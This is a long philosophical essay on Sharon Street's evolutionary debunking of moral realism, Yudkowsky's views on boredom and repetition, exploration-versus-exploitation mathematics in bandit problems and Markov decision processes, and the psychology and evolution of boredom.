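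Berker thinks they are more like the second, because they too explain how evolution could have led to accurate judgements. But he denies that the second defence is any better than the first. Suppose you find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. Halfway through, it describes how people carefully checked books of this kind and destroyed the inaccurate ones. That story gives you no reason to trust the book. If the comparison is right, nobody can defend perception without relying on perception, and judgements about value are no worse off. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katia Vavova has similarly argued that Street's kind of argument would lead to scepticism about everything.

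Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that a version of the third-factor reply works only on an externalist view, where whether evidence undermines a belief can depend on facts the believer isn't aware of. Klenk adds that even on this view, moral realists don't meet the conditions for the reply. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* objects to the debunking argument itself, arguing that it needs assumptions about metaphysics or knowledge that already rule out realism.

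By using two cases, Skarsaune avoids assuming that pleasure is good. The cases show that a realist can accept evolution without accepting that our values are probably mistaken, which is an answer to Street's dilemma. But a realist who claims that we *know* what is valuable has to assert that the first case is the actual one, and Street can then ask what supports that assertion.

### Is pain bad whatever our attitudes?

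Pain seems to be the clearest example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies by asking what makes a sensation a pain, and she considers two possible answers.

One answer is that a sensation can be a pain even if the person feeling it doesn't dislike it. Suppose a patient with a broken leg takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He still has reason to let the leg heal, because he wants to walk. But a realist would have to say that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it, which is hard to believe. The realist would also have to explain why nearly everyone dislikes such sensations if they could have enjoyed them. As Kahane pointed out, natural selection explains this easily.

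The other answer is that a sensation is a pain only if the person dislikes it. This fits reports from patients that, after certain drugs or operations, they felt the same sensation as before but it no longer bothered them. Street prefers this answer and concludes that the badness of pain depends on an attitude after all.

Skarsaune accuses Street of conflating four states: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to stop it, believing there is a reason to stop it, and believing it is bad. Animals that can't form beliefs about reasons can still be in pain, so pain doesn't require either of the last two. As for the first two, realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel already accept that dislike or aversion is part of pain, but they deny that pain's badness depends on anyone's judgement. They think someone who sincerely judges that their own agony isn't bad is usually mistaken.

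So Street and her opponents disagree less about pain than they seem to. Street thinks pain almost always gives the sufferer a reason to stop it. They disagree partly about whether a view counts as realist if it makes the badness of pain depend on the sufferer disliking it. But they still disagree about people who don't think their future pain matters, even though they will dislike it when they feel it.

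### The consistent eccentric

Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would rather schedule an agonising operation for Tuesday than suffer mild discomfort on Wednesday. Most people think he is making a mistake. Realists can explain this by saying that the agony will be bad even though he doesn't care about it now.

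Street wrote a paper defending the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, which Richard Chappell discusses in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one interpretation, the man's indifference disappears at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged. Street observes that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones scheming to make the Tuesday self suffer. This makes him look less like one person with consistent values. If instead he didn't mind the sensation on Tuesday either, her account of pain implies that it wouldn't be pain, and his choice would no longer seem so strange. Filling in these details reduces the problem for constructivism but doesn't remove it. Before Tuesday comes, the man may have no value that favours avoiding the agony, in which case constructivism implies that he has no reason to avoid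 it.

Allan Gibbard's more disturbing example is an ideally consistent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, and none of his other values conflicts with this aim. Constructivism implies that he has conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Korsgaard could say that Cohen's Mafioso had not reflected enough, but Caligula has already done all the reflecting that could make a difference.

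Street accepts this result, and according to Berker she devoted an article to arguing that it isn't as counterintuitive as it seems. A constructivist can add that nearly everyone else has good reason to stop Caligula, since their values condemn torture. A constructivist can also call him cruel and doubt that any actual person has such uniform values, but can't say that he is overlooking a reason to stop torturing people. Realists can say this, although it wouldn't change his behaviour, because he doesn't care about the reason they think he has.

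This is a serious problem for Street's view. Many people are more confident that Caligula has no good reason to torture anyone than they are in any premise of the Darwinian dilemma. If that confidence is justified, they can reasonably reject constructivism even without knowing exactly where Street's argument goes wrong.

A harmless agent could be just as consistent. Suppose an agent wanted only to hear a certain chord for as long as it existed. Constructivism implies that it has no reason to listen to anything else. Some people will accept this conclusion even if they reject the one about Caligula. But anyone who thinks the listener's life is poor, even though the listener is completely satisfied, relies on a standard of value that constructivism doesn't provide.

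### What could settle the dispute

Biologists and psychologists could show that selection influenced our values less than Street supposes. They might discover, for example, that people want children mostly because of custom. But Street says she could make a similar argument from any cause of our values, provided that its influence was extensive and that the best explanation of it didn't mention independent truths. Culture could meet both conditions.

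Street also imagines an alien with entirely different values who considers the Darwinian dilemma and reaches the same conclusion she does, to show that her argument doesn't depend on human values. Berker infers that the argument doesn't depend on evolution either, since a version of it would apply to an alien that had come into existence five minutes ago. Berker also doubts that the argument is free of value judgements, because Street relies on intuitions about when pain gives someone a reason. If Berker is right about this, constructivism faces a version of the charge Street makes against realism.

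An experiment therefore couldn't decide between realism and constructivism. The choice depends on whether people may use some of their value judgements to defend the others, and on whether it is harder to believe that Caligula makes no mistake or that he violates a standard independent of anyone's attitudes.

Some recent work raises the question of how much would change if realism were true. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson argues that people often state truths about value that don't depend on their minds. Street imagined two communities that use "good" for different properties, with no independent standard to show which use is better. Williamson replies that both communities could still be stating truths of this kind.

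Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts this reply but argues that knowing such truths wouldn't settle what to do. Suppose a couple learn that they ought to have a child. Under a rival standard, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin", they ought-twin not to have one. They ought to follow the first standard, but they ought-twin to follow the second. They can't decide between the standards by learning more about either, and Clarke-Doane thinks they can do so only by forming an intention.

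One might object that the couple have no reason to care about a standard that a philosopher made up. Clarke-Doane would answer that "reason" has a twin as well. The argument applies to any view on which claims about what people ought to do state facts, including constructivism as much as realism. A couple who worked out that their own values favoured having a child would still have to decide whether to act on them.

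## Whether the best plan is to repeat the best thing

An agent that wants only to hear one chord can simply play it over and over. Yudkowsky thinks agents with much harder tasks could end up in a similar position. *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as three human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He worries that an agent could be superb at getting what it wants and not mind repetition at all.

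He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it doesn't know the best way to make them or to gather raw materials, so it puts a lot of effort into finding out. As it learns, further research brings smaller improvements, so it does less research and makes more paperclips. In the end it puts nearly all its effort into repeating the best method it knows. Aliens with no taste for novelty might likewise spend their whole history replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they ever found.

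Like any agent with something left to learn, the machine has to balance exploration (trying options of unknown worth) against exploitation (using the best option known). Yudkowsky rejects the inference that any rational agent will therefore get bored with the familiar now and then. He thinks human boredom is one way of exploring, and not the most efficient. Natural selection may have favored boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but people now value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. For the machine, exploring is worthwhile only while it leads to more paperclips.

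Yudkowsky claims that an efficient agent with no wish for variety would end up repeating itself, and that this would be a poor sort of future. Mathematics can help assess only the first claim.

### The repetitions people don't mind

Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, although it consists of the same few movements for a lifetime. Yudkowsky sorts such exceptions to boredom into two groups. Some activities, such as breathing and cell division, are so simple that people couldn't avoid repeating them, and everything more interesting depends on them. Others, such as thinking and changing one's beliefs to fit the evidence, are so general that they leave room for endless variety. A physicist who got tired of evidence and, for variety, believed whatever she read on an internet forum would stop discovering anything.

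People want novelty at the level in between, that of individual games, songs and problems. Playing one level of a video game forever would be dull, and changing the colours slightly each time wouldn't help, because the player would learn nothing new. Yudkowsky presents this as how boredom ought to work in the long run. He expects that people's actual boredom responds to cruder signs, such as how predictable something is.

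Yudkowsky applies the idea to an imaginary conscious chess program. Every game seems different to the program until it can watch its own code and sees that it has been running the same routine for every move. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence might spoil all new problems for him in the same way. He thinks this is unlikely, and adds that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt its own reasoning from boredom, just as people don't get bored of breathing.

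Some of the essay's readers suggested simpler explanations in the comments. They said people don't tire of breathing because they do it as a means to something else, or because they don't notice it. The first explanation can't be right as it stands, since people do tire of assembly-line work they do only for the wages. The second works better for breathing than for thinking, which often takes a person's full attention.

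Another reader doubted that most people share Yudkowsky's standard. Many, the reader said, are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and want a new car for its status rather than to learn from it. Someone replied that even these people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Both descriptions may be accurate, because how repetitive a life looks depends on how finely one describes it. Anyone who wants to prove something about repetition therefore has to define first what counts as being in the same situation twice.

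### When a trial is worth making

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates exploration and exploitation with an agent facing levers that give different rewards. The agent doesn't have time to pull them all, so it should try some, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then stick with one. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

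A small example shows how little such an agent may need to explore. Suppose a known option yields a reward of 1 per step. An untried option has a 1 per cent chance of yielding 1.1 every time, and otherwise always yields 0. One trial will reveal which. The agent has N steps left, including any trial.

- **Cost of the trial:** the agent gives up a certain 1 for an expected 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, so it loses 0.989 on average.
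- **Benefit of the trial:** there is a 1 per cent chance of an extra 0.1 on each of the remaining N − 1 steps, which is worth 0.001 × (N − 1) on average.

The trial's expected gain exceeds its expected loss only if N is more than 990. With 10,000 steps left, the agent gains about 9 points on average by making the trial. With 500 left, it loses about half a point, so it should never find out what the other option yields. An agent that has no fixed end to its life, but values each step slightly less than the one before, should make the trial only if it discounts the future by less than 1/990, or about 0.1 per cent, per step.

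Whatever the trial reveals, the agent then repeats one option for the rest of its life. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, it goes back to the option it started with. It has no reason to try the other again, since the payoffs don't change. It also has no reason to delay the trial, because if the other option turns out to be better, the agent will have missed the higher payoff on every step it waited. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves something similar for a more complicated problem with one safe option and one risky one, where some optimal plan never returns to the risky option after choosing the safe one.

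Yudkowsky asks in passing whether people become more tolerant of repetition as they age because they have less time left to use anything they discover. In the example, an agent with 500 steps left would tolerate more repetition for this reason, but psychologists would have to determine whether older people do too.

An agent that stops exploring can miss something better without having made a mistake. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) considers a seller who doesn't know how demand varies with price. If the seller starts with probabilities for each possibility and updates them correctly, the plan with the best average result always settles on one price after a finite number of experiments, and that price may be wrong. The paper concedes that sellers may find this unsettling, because each seller experiences only one of the cases in the average. *The Finite-Horizon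 Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) adds that this kind of permanent ignorance depends on discounting later rewards, and cites a 1981 proof that a standard rule leads to complete learning when there is no discounting. An agent that cared equally about every step of an endless future would always have enough time left to justify a trial like the one in the example.

When rewards are noisy, the advice to explore first and exploit afterwards also needs correcting. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) describe a company that shows visitors two versions of its website, picks the more profitable one and uses it for the rest of the month. They measure a strategy by its regret, which is how much less it earns on average than always using the better option would. Over a long enough period, the best strategy that commits after a testing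 phase has twice the regret of the best strategy that stays free to switch. A company that has committed can't switch if the option it chose did well in testing but later disappoints.

This corrects the account of when the agent explores, but it doesn't bring back much variety. Suppose the two options' average rewards differ by half a standard deviation, and the agent has a million choices to make. Using the leading terms of the formulas that Garivier and colleagues derive, the strategy that commits chooses the worse option about 220 times and the flexible one about 110 times. The flexible agent never rules out trying the worse option again, but it chooses the better one more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

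In the supplement's own example, a superintelligent machine wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one galaxy on trying different kinds, never the same one twice. Once the expected improvements had become tiny, it would abruptly switch to turning the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. The machine can safely commit itself to that cheesecake because the example stipulates that tastiness stays the same once the machine has learned it.

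### Why a fixed rule can be the best rule

These examples are instances of a general result. A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. At each step, the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. It receives a reward *r*, and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent wants to maximise the expected total, which is the average value of

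r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In principle it could do this by a very complicated plan that took account of everything that had ever happened to it, or tossed coins. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard proof that it doesn't need to. If there are finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal plan always takes the same action in the same state. The proof depends on an equation for v(s), the most that an agent can expect to earn starting from s:

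v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s, and the sum is over all possible next states. The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the agent reached s, so an action that was best the last time the agent was in s is still best now.

The result guarantees only that *some* optimal plan has this form. If two actions are equally good, an agent can alternate between them without doing worse, so even a very slight wish for variety would make alternating the better plan. Taking the same action in the same state also doesn't always produce a monotonous life. A farmer who follows one fixed rule sows in spring and harvests in autumn, and if the weather is uncertain, every year may be different.

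If outcomes are certain as well, a fixed rule does lead to a loop. The number of states is finite, so the agent must eventually return to one it has been in before. It then makes the same choices, with the same results, and returns again. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025) compares this path to a lasso, because the agent travels the first stretch once and then repeats the loop forever. The paper studies agents that maximise their long-run average reward instead of a discounted total, but any fixed rule produces a lasso in a world like this.

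*Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, for an agent maximising its long-run average reward, at least one best loop visits no state twice before it closes. Any loop that revisits a state can be split there into smaller loops. Its average reward can't be higher than that of the best smaller loop, so the agent loses nothing by repeating that one alone.

A plan that ends in a loop need not be monotonous, because the loop can be very long. A world of just 40 on-off switches has more than a trillion states, and an agent that visited one a second could go nearly 35,000 years without repeating any. Even an agent that loved novelty more than anything would end up in a loop in such a world, because it would run out of new states. The paperclip machine's life is so monotonous because its loop is short, and the loop is short because the machine values only paperclips.

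### Rewards that depend on what came before

In all the examples so far, an option pays the same however recently the agent chose it. People's enjoyment often isn't like that. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and each pays half as much if the agent has just done it:

| Last action | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 |

An agent that always does A receives 1 on the first step and 0.5 on every later step, so its average falls towards 0.5. If it always does B, its average falls towards 0.4. If it alternates, it receives 1 and 0.8 in turn and averages 0.9. These three patterns are the only loops that don't revisit a state before they close, so alternating is the best plan in the long run.

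The theorem still holds, because the last action is now part of the state. The agent follows one fixed rule, B after A and A after B, and its behaviour is a loop of length two. It already knows exactly how much reward each option gives, and it switches because that does better than repeating its favourite, not to explore. So a well-informed agent will repeat the best thing only if that thing is still the best after the agent has done it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* allows for this by limiting its conclusion about cheesecake to agents whose preferences include no penalty for boredom. Whether repeated experiences actually become worth less is a separate question.

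Loss aversion can be another reason to keep switching. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) studies agents that mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. Such an agent may keep switching between options indefinitely, even though it has nothing to learn about them. This could happen because an agent that has fallen behind may want to gamble, while one that is ahead may prefer to play safe.

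Many people would find endless alternation between two things almost as dull as doing one. The table doesn't describe what these people want, because their rewards must depend on more than the last step. Suppose a pianist has ten pieces, and each pleases her fully only if she has played the other nine since she last played it. Her best plan is to rotate through all ten. If each piece pleased her only the first time she played it, she would need a new one every day, and she would eventually run out if the supply were finite. If the supply were endless, the theorem wouldn't apply to her, because her state would have to include every piece she had ever played and the number of possible states would be unlimited.

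### Whether any capable agent needs boredom

Tim Tyler, a regular critic of Yudkowsky's views on this subject, argued in the discussion below *In Praise of Boredom* that boredom is useful to practically any agent with goals. An agent searching a large space of possibilities wastes effort if it keeps sampling the same part, so it should tend to move on, which is how boredom appears in behaviour. The paperclip machine lacks this tendency only because Yudkowsky supposed it has little left to find. On Tyler's view, a prospector would have reason to tire of a seam only once it stopped yielding gold.

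In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, Elpidorou makes a related case. He says the function of boredom is to alert an agent to an unsatisfactory situation and push it to do something else. Without it, an agent that learns for itself might be endlessly amused by one stimulus or keep learning the same fact. He notes that some AI researchers have tried to program boredom into machines because it may help the machines learn on their own. But he says it would be foolish to claim that future machines will necessarily be bored.

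If boredom is whatever performs this function, then the agent that compared 0.989 with 0.001 × (N − 1) already had some of it, without needing an unpleasant feeling or a liking for new things. The agent was calculating how much it would gain by finding something out, which *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* calls the "value of information". A curious person may dig at an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find treasure. A calculating agent could notice that such digging sometimes turns up treasure, and decide to check odd patches whenever doing so takes little effort.

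The supplement adds that an agent like this would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. People open car doors to get into cars, and nobody wishes for a drug that would make opening the door a delight. This is convincing for an agent that can estimate the value of information well, but less so for one that can't, because a rough urge to move on may serve it better than a bad calculation. Our ancestors presumably couldn't estimate it well, and some psychologists model boredom as a signal that there may be something better to do.

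Tyler's argument is strongest when the world keeps changing. Suppose the option that had a 1 per cent chance of yielding 1.1 changes every 5,000 steps, with the same chance each time. If the agent knows when the changes come, each stretch is a new problem with N = 5,000. It's then worth trying the option at the start of every stretch, so the agent should never stop exploring permanently. If the option changed every 500 steps, though, it would never be worth trying, because the agent couldn't use a discovery for long enough. So exploration is worthwhile in a changing world only if the world doesn't change too fast.

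Competition is another reason to vary one's actions. If someone always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can win by always playing paper, so the safest plan is to choose at random. Grand-Clément's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns an agent whose surroundings follow fixed probabilities, not one whose opponents learn from what it does. An agent with rivals may also need to keep learning just to keep up with them.

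So Tyler is right that the behaviour is widely useful, and that it could last a very long time in an agent with a difficult task or clever rivals. But an agent should explore only as much as the possible gain justifies, which may not be much. In the changing world just described, the agent never explores on more than one step in 5,000. People, by contrast, want to hear new songs even when they have no reason to think the new ones will be better, and they would still want to if they knew that the best song had already been written. Tyler concedes that human boredom isn't entirely instrumental, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that people also want novelty for its own sake.

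They also disagree about whether it would matter if people lost this extra part. Yudkowsky has said that a future in which agents explored only as much as was efficient would be boring and worthless. Tyler sees no good reason to believe that, and the calculations don't provide one, because they only predict how often such agents would try something new. Someone who doesn't value variety for its own sake could accept every prediction and see nothing wrong with the result.

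### What an optimal plan depends on

A plan is optimal only relative to some set of rewards. If action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0.8, the best plan is to do A every time. If repeating either action halves its reward, the best plan is to alternate. The same method produces both answers, but it can't determine which set of rewards an agent should have.

Suppose a friend tells the pianist that, since the Bach prelude is her favourite piece, it would be irrational to play anything else. If she enjoys the prelude less after playing it yesterday, the friend has misjudged how rewarding it would be to play it again. If she would enjoy it just as much but wants some variety in what she plays, then variety is one of the goals her plan has to meet. The friend can reach his conclusion only by leaving that goal out, and he would need a better reason for doing so than the fact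 that her taste for variety evolved.

The paperclip machine is equally safe from criticism in the other direction. Another page of the supplement, *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, answers people who expect such a machine to eventually tire of its work. The machine's actions aren't wrong answers to the question of how to have fun, because it isn't trying to have fun. A value realist might still call its existence a poor one.

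The calculations can change what an agent does when it wants variety only as a means. If the pianist varied her practice because she thought it made her play better, and then found that she improved faster by repeating one piece, she would have a good reason to repeat it. She can also use the calculations to work out how much enjoyment she loses by varying what she plays. Suppose the prelude always gives her 1 unit of enjoyment and her second-favourite piece always gives her 0.8. If she alternates them, she loses an average of 0.1 units a day compared with playing only the prelude. Whether that is too much depends on how much she cares about variety, and she has to put a figure on that before she can use the calculation to choose a plan.

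## Whether the dislike of repetition is a leftover of a search that got stuck

Before the pianist can choose a plan, she has to decide how much her wish for variety should count. Someone might tell her to ignore it because of how it may have evolved. Natural selection works by small steps, each of which usually has to bring an immediate benefit, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, a position better than all those near it but worse than one further off. On this argument, if people's dislike of repetition arose this way, an agent that can see the better position has no reason to respect it.

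Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest that evolution got stuck this way with the human appendix. The appendix easily becomes infected, and without surgery the infection can kill, so our ancestors would probably have done better without one. But a small appendix gets infected more often than a large one. Selection couldn't shrink the organ gradually without making infections more common, and it was unlikely to remove the organ in one step.

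To judge whether boredom resembles the appendix, we need to know what boredom does.

### What boredom does

*The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) proposes that mental fatigue and boredom both reflect opportunity costs, meaning what a person gives up by carrying on with the present task. Psychologists used to explain fatigue as the loss of some resource in the brain, perhaps glucose. On this newer account, fatigue reflects the value of pausing to think over past experience, and boredom reflects the value of learning something new. The full value of an action is Q + VOI, where Q is the reward a person expects from it on present knowledge and VOI is the value of the information it would bring. A person gets bored when this sum is low for the current task compared with the alternatives.

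In a simulation meant to explain why boredom grows with time, an agent has a steady option that always gives a reward of 1 and a drifting option whose reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability. The drifting option's expected reward stays at 0, but the longer the agent ignores it, the further its reward may have moved. The chance that it exceeds 1 is 31 per cent after 4 steps and 46 per cent after 100, when the possible gain is also much larger. At some point the drifting option becomes worth checking, although the steady option has not changed.

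Agrawal and colleagues support the model with three experiments that Geana and others published in 2016. In one, people guessed the next number in a series between 0 and 100. Some series clustered around an average that people could learn, some were completely random, and in a third version the experimenters told people each number before they guessed. People reported more boredom when their errors were changing less, which suggests that they got bored when they stopped learning.

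In another experiment, people could switch between these versions. They spent most of their time on the one with an average to learn, though the one that gave them the answers would have paid more. In the last experiment, people chose repeatedly between two uncertain options, knowing that another task would follow. Those who expected a more interesting task found the current one more boring, even though they couldn't leave it early. People who reported more boredom also explored more.

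These results fit the model, but they don't prove that boredom caused the exploring. They also depend on people's reports of how they feel, which Agrawal and colleagues admit may not track the underlying process. In one study they mention, a task chosen to be boring raised people's fatigue ratings more than one chosen to demand effort.

*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) suggests that opportunity costs explain only part of boredom, since effort and fatigue can signal the same costs. It also rejects the idea that boredom is just a need for novelty, since regular family meals can be absorbing and people can be bored by experimental art or a lecture in a foreign language, even when it is new to them. The paper proposes that people have a "Goldilocks" zone of mental engagement, which they can leave by being engaged too little or too much. On this account, people monitor how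 engaged they are and feel bored when that doesn't match how engaged they want to be.

Some experiments suggest that people get bored when they have too much or too little control, and when a task is too easy or too hard. Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, describe one in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a computer and either won or lost every round. Those who felt they had a lot of control, or very little, reported the most boredom. In another, people did an air traffic control task and were most bored when it was very easy or very hard. Trudel and colleagues compare boredom to the body's regulation of its temperature. They report no new data and concede that these experiments measured engagement only indirectly.

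If this is right, repeating a task bores people when it leaves their minds too little to do. A wish for variety in someone who isn't bored would need a separate explanation.

Boredom can also lead people to hurt themselves. In one study, people sat in an empty room with nothing to do but think. They had already felt an electric shock and had said they would pay to avoid another, but many found the time so unpleasant that they chose to shock themselves. In later studies, people made to feel bored gave themselves more shocks than people made to feel sad. In a different experiment, people in a room with things they were not allowed to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, reported more boredom than people in an empty room. A hidden camera showed that many people in both rooms broke the rules by playing with the objects or getting up to pace.

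Outside the laboratory, people who are easily bored have higher rates of depression, anxiety, problem gambling, and drug and alcohol use. These are correlations, and depression could cause boredom as easily as the reverse. One study that Danckert and Elpidorou discuss asked people about their boredom several times during a long test of attention. Boredom at the start didn't predict early mistakes. Later, people who had made more mistakes became more bored, and people who were more bored went on to make more mistakes. The causation may therefore run in both directions.

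### Three ways to be stuck

Someone who dismisses the dislike of repetition as a local optimum could mean any of these:

- Selection got stuck. A different trait would have left our ancestors more descendants, but selection couldn't reach it by small steps.
- The world has changed. The trait served our ancestors well but fits modern life badly.
- A person's own life is stuck. Somebody could have a better life than the present one, but their feelings about repetition keep them from reaching it.

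Bostrom and Sandberg's work helps to separate these. For any proposed improvement to human nature, they ask why we haven't already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so a balance that suited our ancestors no longer suits us. We may value something other than fitness. Or selection may have been limited in a way we aren't, for example by being trapped at a local optimum.

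They list boredom with jealousy, anxiety and sadness, as a feeling that may have been essential for survival and reproduction but makes people's lives worse. They don't give it as an example of a trap. So in their view, selection may have produced the level of boredom that leaves the most descendants, and people could still have good reason to want less of it.

There is little evidence that selection got stuck on the dislike of repetition. To show that it did, a biologist would have to identify a trait that would have made our ancestors fitter and explain why every small step towards it would have made them less fit. People differ in how easily they get bored. If they inherit any of this difference, selection could have adjusted the tendency a little each generation until it was about right for the conditions. It is more plausible that selection got stuck on the *kind* of mechanism. Perhaps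 people who accurately calculated the value of information would have left more descendants than people who felt an unpleasant urge to move on, but no series of small improvements led from the urge to the calculation.

### Why being stuck wouldn't matter much

If the biologists did find such a trap, the pianist would learn that some other trait would have given her ancestors more descendants. It's hard to see why she should wish she had that trait. People with it might never tire of anything that brought in food or children, and might lose interest in everything else, including music.

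The comparison with the appendix is misleading because removing an infected appendix happens to be good for both the person and their fitness. People are glad to be rid of it because it hurts and could kill them. The infection also lowers their fitness, but that isn't why they see a surgeon.

The fittest trait isn't always the best one by our standards. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate, and ask why we aren't more compassionate already. One likely reason is that compassionate people sometimes spared enemies who later returned and defeated them. Greater compassion would then have reduced fitness, even though many people would think it an improvement. By the same reasoning, a change that increases fitness can be worse by our standards. Even if selection had reached the highest possible fitness, that wouldn't give the values it produced any authority, since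 an origin in selection neither supports nor refutes a value.

The charge has more force against the pianist who took her boredom as a sign that she had nothing more to gain from the Bach prelude. She would want to know if selection had made boredom a less reliable sign than it could have been. But she would have just as much reason to check its reliability if it were the best sign selection could have produced and had since gone out of date.

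### Whether boredom has gone out of date

Bostrom and Sandberg think human attention may be outdated in this way. Our ancestors had to notice predators and enemies at the edge of their vision and rarely needed to shut everything else out. People now have to concentrate for hours on abstract material, so they may be too easily distracted for modern life.

A similar argument applies to boredom. Learning medicine takes years, and much of it is repetitive. If people get more bored when they know of something more interesting, as Geana's last experiment and the Lego puzzle experiment suggest, then a student with a phone in her pocket may be bored by a textbook that would have held her attention without the phone. Her boredom would be an accurate sign that something more entertaining is available, but a poor guide to whether she should become a doctor.

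Selection works too slowly to have corrected this. Bostrom and Sandberg estimate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes about 2,300 years.

But boredom may adjust without new mutations. Elpidorou, in *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, argues that it works like a thermostat that changes its own setting as it learns what to expect. After a month in a quiet village, a person may need less stimulation than before. This flexibility can also do harm. Elpidorou describes a similar problem with high blood pressure. A body that keeps predicting danger keeps its pressure high, and its organs adapt to that level. Each adjustment makes sense given the prediction, but the result can be fatal. Similarly, Trudel and colleagues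 suggest that people may come to expect so much engagement that few activities can provide it, and so get bored more often.

Modern life also includes tasks far more monotonous than gathering food. If a worker tightens the same bolt all day and longs to leave, the boredom may be an accurate response to a bad job. So changed conditions alone don't show whether boredom is now too strong, too weak, or about right.

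Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if a trait helped fitness, reducing it will probably have some effect that would have lowered fitness, and anyone who can't identify that effect should suspect a nasty surprise. A plausible effect of reducing boredom is that a person would stay too long in unrewarding situations. If they don't mind that, one reason for caution disappears, though the change may still fail for other reasons. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), the updated version of the paper, compares the warning to G. K. Chesterton's advice that nobody should clear away a fence across a road until they know why someone put it there.

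### Two posts about editing boredom out

Two posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, consider the possibility that a whole life could get stuck. *Utopic Nightmares* starts from the common complaint that a perfect world would be boring. It accepts that boredom has been useful, for example in driving science forward, but suggests that further discoveries may one day hardly improve anyone's life. People could then remove boredom from their minds, or choose when and how to feel it. The post compares this to how people already avoid company that makes them feel terrible. In the comments, the writer adds that people value new experiences now because they would be bored without them, and that beings who could alter their preferences might not need novelty.

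The reply, *Against Against Boredom*, presents what it calls a "toy moral theory". It imagines an agent that tries to keep as many possible futures open as it can. At each time *t*, the agent estimates V(t), the number of future states it could still reach. If it dies, V is zero. The agent feels pleasure when V goes up and pain when V goes down, which we can write as

R(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1)

Here R(t) is the reward the agent feels at time *t*. Gaining a key that opens five more rooms is pleasant, and losing it is painful. The agent learns from these feelings to do whatever increases V.

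Eventually it may reach a position where no small change would increase V. V then stays the same, so R is zero and the agent feels neither pleasure nor pain. The post points out that its feelings could have been different. Suppose we add a constant *c*:

R(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1) + c

When nothing changes, an agent with a positive *c* feels endless bliss, and one with a negative *c* suffers. Since people suffer when nothing changes, the post infers that evolution gave them a negative *c*, and suggests that this helps them leave places where they would otherwise be stuck.

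The constant can't do this in every agent. Over N steps, the rewards add up to

V(N) − V(0) + cN

Every plan of N steps includes the same amount cN, so an agent that compared whole plans of equal length would choose the same one whatever *c* was. But *c* matters to a simpler learner, which repeats whatever felt good and drops whatever felt bad. Such a learner may never move if *c* is 0, because standing still feels neutral. If *c* is −2, standing still feels bad, so it tries something else.

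But with a *c* of −2, gaining one new option also feels bad, because 1 − 2 is −1. The learner will quit when progress is slow as well as when there is none. A beginner who takes up the violin, gets bored when improvement slows, and moves on to the flute and then the drums may remain a beginner at all three. Boredom keeps this person from getting stuck on one instrument, but they would need to put up with some tedium to become good at anything.

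### Taking a step downhill on purpose

*Against Against Boredom* compares boredom to simulated annealing, a method that computers use to search through more possibilities than they could ever check. The name comes from metalworking, in which a smith heats a metal and cools it slowly to make it less brittle. The method works as follows:

1. Start from some solution and pick a small change at random.
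2. If the change makes the solution better, accept it.
3. If it makes the solution worse by an amount L, accept it with probability e^(−L/T), where *e* is about 2.718 and T is a number called the temperature.
4. Repeat, lowering the temperature little by little.

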